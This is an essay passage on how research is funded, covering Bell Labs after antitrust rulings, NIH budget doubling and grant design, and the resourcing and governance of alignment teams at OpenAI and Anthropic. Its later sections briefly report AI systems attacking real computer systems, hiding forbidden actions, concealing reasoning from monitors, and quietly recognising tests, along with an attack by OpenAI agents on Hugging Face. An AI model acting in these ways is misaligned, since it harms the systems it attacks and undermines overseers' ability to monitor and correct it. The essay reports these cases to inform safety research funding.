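Between 1955 and 1960 each Bell patent received an average of 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17 per cent more than the expected 0.115. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited the patents 32 per cent more often, and everyone else only 6 per cent more. Four large companies gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent agreements with AT&T. They did not cite the Bell patents any more than before, which makes it unlikely that citations rose simply because the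 technology had become fashionable.

Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications. Manufacturers could now use AT&T's telephone patents for free, but they had hardly any customers because the operating companies still bought from Western Electric. Stanley Barnes, one of the officials involved, had said in 1954 that licensing alone would be "only good window dressing".

Losing its patent income did Bell Labs little harm, because telephone customers had already paid for its research. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T's research spending kept pace with its revenue. A company that depended on selling licences would have suffered far more. But the decree changed the laboratory's mission, and lawyers made that change without asking the scientists. AT&T could no longer enter other industries, and the share of its patents related to telecommunications rose.

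### The break-up and what followed

In 1974 the government sued again, alleging that AT&T used its control of local networks to keep out rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. William Baker, the president of Bell Labs, told a Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories". The Department of Defense intervened once more, but this time the Justice Department persisted. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local operating companies, and on 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional firms.

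Government negotiators had foreseen that Bell Labs might do less pure research, and expected the gains from competition to outweigh the loss. Harold Greene, the judge who oversaw the settlement, was more optimistic. He thought Bell Labs would still learn from practical experience, because AT&T was keeping its factories and long-distance network.

The licence fees stopped, and AT&T now charged its remaining businesses for research according to their size. It put executives from those businesses in charge of product development, though research stayed independent of them. About 4,000 employees moved to another AT&T subsidiary and 3,000 to Bellcore, a laboratory owned jointly by the regional companies, leaving Bell Labs with about 18,000. Managers cut back work in social psychology and regulatory economics and began some in robotics.

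Baker's prediction did not come true quickly. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found that the break-up had caused no major change in staffing or funding, although he worried about secrecy and the future stability of funding. By his later count (reprinted in the National Research Council's 2006 report *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*), the number of researchers at the companies descended from the Bell System rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 by 2001.

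By that time AT&T had split again. *AT&T restructures into three independent entities* (Kotelly, 1995) reported that the company planned to divide Bell Labs in two. About a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T, and most of the rest joined its former equipment business, which became independent as Lucent Technologies in 1996. Lucent spent roughly 1 per cent of its revenue on research. A fixed share like this protects researchers from managers who want to economise, but not from a fall in sales. As Lucent spun off businesses and its market collapsed after 2000, research funding shrank too.

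Bell Labs also lost some of its reputation in 2002. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist there, had published a long series of astonishing results on transistors made from organic materials, some supposedly a single molecule thick. Physicists elsewhere could not reproduce them, and some noticed that graphs from different experiments contained identical random noise. An outside committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined, and Bell Labs dismissed Schön. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data.

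The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct but questioned whether senior colleagues had been sceptical enough. Universities with no shareholders have had similar frauds, so the affair is better evidence about supervision than about the commercial pressure on Lucent or the lab's decline.

Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the combined firm withdrew from basic physics, the open-ended research that had made Bell Labs famous, to concentrate on work closer to its products. Nokia, the Finnish maker of network equipment, took over the combined firm in 2016 and still owns Bell Labs in 2026, about a century after the laboratory was founded. The laboratory's researchers now work mainly on communications and computing.

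### Why the basic research went

The licence fees ended in 1984, but the number of researchers at Bell Labs went on rising for years, because AT&T could still pay them from its very profitable long-distance business. That timing fits poorly with the common view that the loss of monopoly income caused the decline. Bell Labs did immediately lose the protection its research budget had enjoyed. The budget now depended on a corporate decision that managers could revisit every year, and they had new reasons to want the money for other things.

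The National Research Council committee thought competition and falling telephone prices began the reduction in long-term research. Its chairman, Robert Lucky, had spent much of his career at Bell Labs, so he knew the laboratory well but may also have been nostalgic for it. On this account, shorter horizons were a result of competition, not a separate cause of the reduction. A manager whose rival may have a better product next year will find it hard to defend a physics project that might become useful in twenty years.

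However, companies that never had a telephone monopoly also cut back on research. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that large American corporations shifted away from science between 1980 and 2006, and that their scientists in a range of industries published less. They linked the decline to globalisation and to companies operating in fewer lines of business. They did not find that science had become less useful for invention.

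The explanation that companies narrowed their range of businesses fits Bell Labs particularly well. Basic research often produces results in unexpected fields, and Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with many kinds of business can use more of them. Before 1984, AT&T made components, telephones and switches and ran the network that used them. Each later split left the laboratory's owner with fewer ways to profit from unexpected results, so the same physics programme became a worse investment even if the physics was just as good.

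Changes in science and technology explain why Bell Labs lost its lead better than why it withdrew from basic research in 2008. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* dates the end of the laboratory's unrivalled position to the 1960s, when Silicon Valley came to the fore. That was two decades before the break-up, and AT&T's own transistor licences had helped Silicon Valley rise. Bell Labs would probably have lost its lead whatever the courts did, but a laboratory can lose its lead without giving up basic research. Competition and the narrowing scope of its parent companies better explain the withdrawal, though nobody can measure how much each contributed when there is only one laboratory to study.

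Universities have taken over some of the work, but *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that they cannot fully replace corporate laboratories, which brought several disciplines together on a large scale to solve practical problems. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that fewer patents now build on novel science, and that this decline is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research. The withdrawal may have contributed to the decline, but companies may also have left fields that were becoming harder to turn into products.

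### What the monopoly cost

Admirers of Bell Labs tend to overlook the rest of the Bell System. Until the government intervened, AT&T prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network. It also adopted some of its own laboratory's inventions slowly or not at all, because it had few competitors. Once customers could buy office switchboards from other manufacturers, AT&T's share of sales fell from 100 to 24 per cent in eight years. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this partly to AT&T's higher prices and its slowness in introducing new products.

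In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) tried to measure how much invention the monopoly had prevented. They compared patenting in technologies where the Bell System had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in the first group than expected from the comparison, an increase of 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 31 per cent). The Bell companies themselves filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 per cent, but their number of top inventions did not fall. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that an earlier break-up would have brought more innovation.

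Defenders of Bell Labs can fairly answer that patent counts miss much of its value, such as Shannon's information theory, which was published in a paper that anyone could use. The study also stops at 1990, when the laboratory was still drawing on decades of earlier research and had not yet gone to Lucent. But neither point shows that the country needed a telephone monopoly to pay for basic science. If the licence fee was 2.5 per cent of revenue and 30 per cent of the fee went to research, the operating companies spent about 0.75 per cent of their revenue on research. A government could have charged competing telephone companies the same percentage and given the money to a laboratory.

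The laboratory would still have needed a network to supply its problems, and companies willing to share them. Bellcore was close to such a laboratory. Its owners, the seven regional telephone companies, all paid for some core projects, but each could limit what it spent on other projects. They soon began competing in new lines of business and wanted to keep some information from one another. In 1997 they sold Bellcore to SAIC, a technology contractor. The AI companies that host much of today's alignment research already compete more directly than Bellcore's owners did, so a shared laboratory that they could leave at will would probably not last as long.

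## American biomedical research: what fast growth and longer grants did

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran much of the American side of the genome project, gives more than 80 per cent of its budget to outside scientists, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges report *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Researchers at Bell Labs did not have to apply for grants, but most academic biomedical scientists do, usually for an R01, an NIH grant that supports one laboratory's project for three to five years. Because so many laboratories depend on R01s, economists can compare those that received steady money with those that did not, which they could not do with Bell Labs.

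### Doubling in five years

In 1998 a bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the increase. The budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After inflation, it grew by 76 per cent in those five years, compared with 40 per cent in the decade from 1987 to 1997.

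Then the growth stopped. The budget rose by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, and stayed flat for the next two years while prices kept rising. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, cite a forecast that real spending in 2009 would be 13.4 per cent below its 2004 peak. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that even pessimists had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation. The economists' figures for new R01 projects show what this did to applicants:

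| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average applications per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 2.1 |

NIH made 20 per cent fewer new awards in 2006 than in 2003 but received 18 per cent more applications. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model. Suppose a grant is worth V to a scientist, writing an application takes effort worth c, and each application succeeds with probability p. A scientist who needs only one grant can expect to gain pV − c from one application and p(2 − p)V − 2c from two, so a second application is worth writing if p(1 − p)V > c.

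Suppose a grant is worth ten times the effort of applying, so that c = 0.1V, and a second application matters only if the first fails. A scientist with a 90 per cent chance of success on each application gains only 0.09V from a second and does not write it. If cuts reduce that chance to 70 per cent, the second application is worth 0.21V and the scientist writes both. A cut can therefore produce more applications, at least until some people's chances are so poor that they give up. The extra applications take time from research, both to write and to review, because the same scientists review one another's proposals.

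### The cost of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that research has high adjustment costs, the costs of changing size. A growing laboratory has to recruit and train people, buy equipment and put up with disruption. They assume that these costs rise more than in proportion to the growth, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Economists often model this with a square:

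adjustment cost in a year = (units added that year)²

If the cost of growth in a year is the square of the number of units added, adding four units in one year costs 4² = 16, while adding one a year for four years costs 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4.

Fast growth also distorts training. If K is the number of working scientists and δ is the share who leave each year, the number of newcomers a field needs is

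Iₜ = Kₜ − (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

If a field of 100 scientists loses 5 per cent of its members each year and grows to 200 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 25 newcomers in the first year and 29 in the fifth. Once growth stops, in the sixth year, it needs only 10, to replace those who leave. Openings fall by about two-thirds without any budget cut, just as people who began training in the boom are looking for jobs. If the same growth takes ten years, openings fall from about 20 to 10.

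In American biomedical laboratories, graduate students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates on temporary contracts) do most of the hands-on work. The number of postdocs rose rapidly during the doubling, while the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20 to 30 per cent of those in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research.

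Between 2003 and 2006, awards to first-time winners fell by 20 per cent and awards to experienced applicants by 18 per cent, so the grant figures alone do not prove that young researchers lost most. But an established professor who lost a grant usually still had a job, whereas the postdocs on that grant might not. First-time winners were not particularly young either. Their average age had risen from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, a trend that began long before the doubling and that NIH did not use its new money to reverse.

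Funding for alignment research is also rising, and applications for training have already outgrown the supply of mentors, so the field could have a similar surplus of trainees if the growth stops suddenly.

Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a stabilisation fund. Each grant would include an extra payment that the university had to set aside to support researchers when government spending levelled off. They admitted they could not easily predict how well this would work. Universities would have to resist spending the reserve in good years, and some of the money would go unspent while there was research to do.

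### When fast growth may be right

No comparable agency grew slowly over the same period, so nobody knows what NIH would have achieved by doubling its budget over ten years. The number of American biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999 but did not accelerate, which could mean either that rapid growth wasted money or that the extra money improved the papers instead of multiplying them. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, judges the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". He blames the pressure to spend each annual budget and the hiring of young researchers on salaries that lasted only as long as their grants, though he too concedes that comparison with slower growth is difficult.

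The comparison of adjustment costs, 16 against 4, also leaves out the value of doing research sooner. Over the four years, the programme that expands at once does 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 unit-years of work, and the gradual one does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The fast programme's adjustment costs are 12 higher, so it is the better choice if each of its six extra unit-years is worth more than 2 after running costs. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge in a note that they mostly ignored the advantages of early results, such as making later research more productive, though they expected these gains to diminish eventually.

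The same note concedes that a sudden jump would be best if the cost of expanding were mainly fixed. If reorganising a laboratory costs 5 however many people join, expanding in one step costs 5 and expanding in four costs 20. This may be true of buying a large computer, but it is not true of training researchers. An alignment funder that thinks the most useful work has to happen soon may be right to pay for rapid growth, but it would still need a plan for the people it recruits.

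### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained good results in time.

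*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of whether more patient funding produces more breakthroughs. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, chooses scientists instead of projects. It typically appointed scientists for five years and renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, ending 15.5 per cent of appointments, compared with 28.3 per cent at the second. The institute gave scientists it dropped two more years of funding while they looked for other support. By contrast, the typical R01 grant from the NIH lasted three years, and reviewers expected a detailed plan.

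Howard Hughes investigators are already exceptional when the institute appoints them, so the economists compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each person's probability p of being appointed from their earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other details. They then weighted the prize winners in proportion to p/(1 − p), so that one with a 50 per cent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 per cent chance. After dropping 49 people who had no good match, they compared how the two groups' output changed.

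Appointment raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, the number among the most-cited 5 per cent by 55 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 23 to 215 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they changed topics more.

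The two groups' output was similar for the first three years after appointment and diverged only after four or five. A funder who reviewed these scientists after three years would have seen almost no benefit.

The main doubt about the study is selection bias. Before appointment, the investigators had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners, and their output was already rising. Weighting can correct for differences in the record, but not for a jury's ability to recognise someone who is about to try something new. The increase in failures makes it less likely that Howard Hughes simply picked people who were going to succeed anyway. But it could have picked adventurous people, who would have had more successes and more failures under any funder.

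Even if appointment caused the difference, the length of the support may not be the reason, because the investigators also received generous budgets, detailed advice from eminent scientists and freedom to change direction. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study is fairly good evidence that the whole package helps exceptional scientists, but Azoulay and colleagues doubted that a funder could easily extend it to other scientists.

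### Longer grants and short gaps

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of grant length. They asked professors at major American research universities how a hypothetical grant, with its size and duration varied at random, would change their work. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Changing a grant by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. People may behave differently with real money, but the answers suggest that a longer grant does little to encourage risk-taking by someone whose job is insecure.

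European evidence suggests the opposite pattern by career stage. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers and colleagues. Early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but the study found no such effect for advanced researchers. These results do not directly contradict Myers and Tham's, because Veugelers and colleagues measured the effect of winning a grant, while Myers and Tham asked about grant length.

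The evidence on interruptions is stronger. When an R01 ends, the renewal money sometimes arrives late. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories with such a gap cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it, and by more than 90 per cent in the worst month.

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to track what happened to laboratory staff when funding lapsed. They studied only grants that NIH eventually renewed, so failed projects cannot explain their results. More than a fifth of these grants had a funding gap of over 30 days. In laboratories with a single R01, a gap increased the share of staff no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. Roughly half of these additional people seem to have left the country permanently.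 Graduate students and postdocs were affected most, but the researchers found no effect on whether faculty kept working.

Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, perhaps because people in a laboratory whose grant has expired do not know whether the money will arrive in three weeks or never. One scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job by the time the funding arrived.

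Late grants showed no effect on employment or earnings in laboratories with several R01s. This is some support for a stabilisation fund, since even a modest reserve might cover salaries until the money arrives.

### Paying for several years at once

NIH usually pays for a grant one year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* notes that the agency has "no legal obligation" to continue a grant beyond the current budget period, although in the past it nearly always did. In 2025 NIH cancelled 2,291 active grants, withdrawing $2.45 billion, and froze another 1,534. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* that the cancellations hit early-career researchers harder, and they point out that such researchers often depend on a single grant.

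Losing funding also hurt senior scientists. Sean Eddy, a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard, now has an empty laboratory. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), he estimates that the loss set his work back by a decade, and he doubts that he can recover at this stage of his career.

The disruption left NIH far behind on its spending for 2025. It paid for many new grants in full at the start so that it could commit the rest of its budget before the fiscal year ended. AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) reports that such awards rose from $960 million in 2024 to $2.2 billion in 2025. A laboratory with such a grant need not worry about next year's appropriation, but paying up front leaves less money for other applicants.

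Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and supports 100 five-year grants, each costing $1 million a year. Twenty grants end every year, so it can start 20 new ones. If it starts paying for each new grant in full upfront, each costs $5 million immediately, and the $20 million freed by the grants that ended buys only four. The number of new grants then recovers to 8, 12, 16 and finally 20 over the next four years, as the old commitments end.

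NIH only partly switched to paying for grants up front, but the number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The funding rate for early-career applicants fell from 26 to 19 per cent. NIH's leaders said the switch had probably contributed, though more people had also applied.

NIH spent its whole budget in 2025 and 2026, but AAMC found that the number of awards fell in each year. NIH disputes the more pessimistic accounts, and in October NIH (2026) announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators. These investigators may have received a larger share of a smaller total, although AAMC also counted fewer awards for training and career development.

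Congress limited up-front payment in 2026 to the previous year's level. For 2027 the administration has proposed using it for all new and renewed research project grants, which would cause a much sharper fall in awards if NIH switched in a single year. A new alignment funder would have no earlier grants to keep funding, so it could avoid that fall by paying up front from the beginning. With $100 million a year, it would start 20 five-year grants annually and have 100 running by the fifth year. Freeman and Van Reenen also recommend this sort of gradual growth.

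## Alignment teams inside AI companies

Like Bell Labs, alignment teams at AI companies depend on the income of a large business, but they lack the regulatory arrangement that let Bell Labs' parent company add research costs to its customers' bills. They compete with product teams for money and compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. OpenAI once tried to settle that competition in advance with a public promise.

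### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to this.

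OpenAI's pledge was unclear about both the amount of compute and the schedule. "Secured to date" suggests a fixed quantity, but the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which a reader could easily take to include future growth. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

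Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity then doubled annually, to 800 units in the fourth. The readings come out like this:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
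| 20% of each year's actual capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise would give the team fifteen times as much as the least generous. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI could have given the team 2 per cent in its first year and still kept its promise.

In practice the team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The team still published its experiment with GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, though one source said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

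These accounts are anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to them. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. A sixth said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the revolt, and the sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win an argument about compute.

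Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, about ten months into its planned four years, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

### Terms that would have held

To make the promise enforceable, OpenAI would first have had to state the amount of compute in chip-hours, or as a share of its actual capacity, with a minimum for each quarter. The team could then have shown a shortfall within three months instead of waiting until 2027. The promise also needed to hold if OpenAI closed the team, for instance by passing the unused compute to other alignment researchers.

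Even a precise promise needs someone who can enforce it. OpenAI made its compute promise in an announcement rather than in a contract that another party could enforce. It could have signed an agreement with a university or a charity, given an auditor access to the allocation records, and let the other party claim any compute OpenAI still owed. The genome project's ethics researchers had stronger protection because Congress wrote their 5 per cent share into law.

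Managers can reasonably object to fixed quotas because chips are scarce and 25 researchers may not have good uses for a fifth of them every quarter. A smaller guaranteed minimum, with the right to save unused compute, would have met most of this objection and would probably have been worth more to the team than 20 per cent on undefined terms.

Anthropic has since made more precise promises about its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat everyone in the company's public reward scheme for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October. This target is much easier to check than OpenAI's pledge, but it commits Anthropic to a result rather than to resources, and Anthropic both judges the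 result and decides when to change the goal.

### OpenAI's later teams

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over the company's alignment work after Leike left, then followed him to Anthropic in August 2024. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left and later founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. A small Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 to explain and promote OpenAI's purpose, lasted until February 2026.

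OpenAI closed three teams with long-range remits in less than two years, but it continued to do safety research. In May 2024 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. The company has continued that sort of work, and in 2026 it reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

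Some of the researchers may do more good working close to a product than they did in a separate team. But when a team has its own name and leader, the leader can complain if it loses resources, as Leike did. If managers scatter its members across the company, the research can shrink without anyone outside noticing.

### Eighteen months at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has kept its identity but changed its aims. It used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science.

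The team gives practical reasons. Developers can now catch much bad behaviour by reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. This becomes less reliable as models learn to solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than its predecessors. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Interpretability researchers are the obvious people to help investigators find out what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

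The other reason is that the original aim proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together. One describes another model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain a good deal of information.

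The technique's output need not be true in the way a human reader would assume, because the training never directly rewards faithfulness. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the technique to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor models in use, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

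The 18-month horizon may be a sensible response to a capability shift, or the team may simply be planning less far ahead. Eighteen months is half the length of a short NIH grant. But if METR's doubling time of 3.6 months held, the length of task a model can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. At that speed, a five-year plan for studying particular models would be hard to justify.

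Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test. The fact that both teams changed direction is some evidence for the decision, but they share many ideas and both work for companies that need to release models. A product manager would also find it easiest to appreciate work that produces useful results within 18 months.

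It may be a bad time to give up on fully understanding neural networks. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, studied individual units, or neurons, in image and language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the main evidence for their belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make networks very hard to interpret. In the last layer of an older image model, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret.

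Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and naming what each neuron responds to does not yet explain what a whole network does. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. The teams best placed to test Cammarata's claim have just turned to something else.

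On balance, the change looks sound. The team announced and explained it and kept some basic research, so it is an open change of priorities rather than drift. The danger over the next few years is that there will always be another incident to investigate, and urgent requests could gradually occupy the whole team unless it sets aside people for the slower work.

### The trust and the foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a legal structure that is supposed to protect their purpose from investors. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This is a weak protection by itself, because the directors do the balancing and, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over it.

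Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. It has no vote on other shareholder matters. Trustees who objected to a model's release would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them, because they could not forbid the release themselves.

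Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four was vacant in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trust had the power to fill the seat, but while it was vacant, the trust could have lost a vote even if all its directors agreed.

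Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The agreement that governs the trust is not public. The writer "loops" presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, since the company's charter gives them no way to override it.

The founders have a separate source of control. Just before the listing, Anthropic planned to issue one special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share would carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the founders would use it to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Employees also get a class of shares with votes on a few matters.

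Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Bernanke knows a great deal about crises and institutions under political pressure, but he would presumably need others to tell him whether a model was safe.

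On paper, OpenAI's non-profit parent has more power than Anthropic's trust. In the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of the operating company's shares and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can also require changes to a model or stop its release, which is a more direct power than the trust has.

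However, the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors. Only Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Directors who had approved a risky plan on the company's board would have had to overrule themselves on the foundation's board to stop it.

In November 2023, under OpenAI's earlier structure, its non-profit board used its clear authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. An owner's power to dismiss a chief executive can therefore fail in practice if employees side with the executive.

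Public officials were more effective. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Neither attorney general had a stake in the company or depended on its staff.

Anthropic's trust has faced no comparable public test. It may have influenced decisions privately, but an institution meant to restrain a company in an emergency is hard to assess until one happens.

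### Selling shares

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and completed it in November. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes of stock, only one of which the company offered to the public. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. One buyer was Broadcom, which also supplies the company with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments.

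OpenAI was also preparing an IPO. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's filing to be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Axios also thought Anthropic's duty to humanity might lead some investors to value its shares less.

The new shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but the company has other reasons to care about growth. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, almost seven times what the listing raised. By his reading, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. If revenue fell short, managers would have to cut spending, and Anthropic has announced no rule that reserves a share of its money for alignment.

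### Staying or leaving

Company researchers can examine a model before its release, look at its internal activity, and see how it behaved during training, access that outsiders cannot easily get. They can also apply findings quickly, as Anthropic did when it built monitors based on its interpretability research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and now one of the companies' leading critics, concedes that their staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

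In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Bengio (2026) argues that safety-minded employees should leave these companies. He says their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a better monitor may help a company release a model that it should have held back.

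Bengio wrote after a series of resignations, including that of Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the non-profit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He does not single out Anthropic, but says it was partly luck that the company had avoided anything as bad as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

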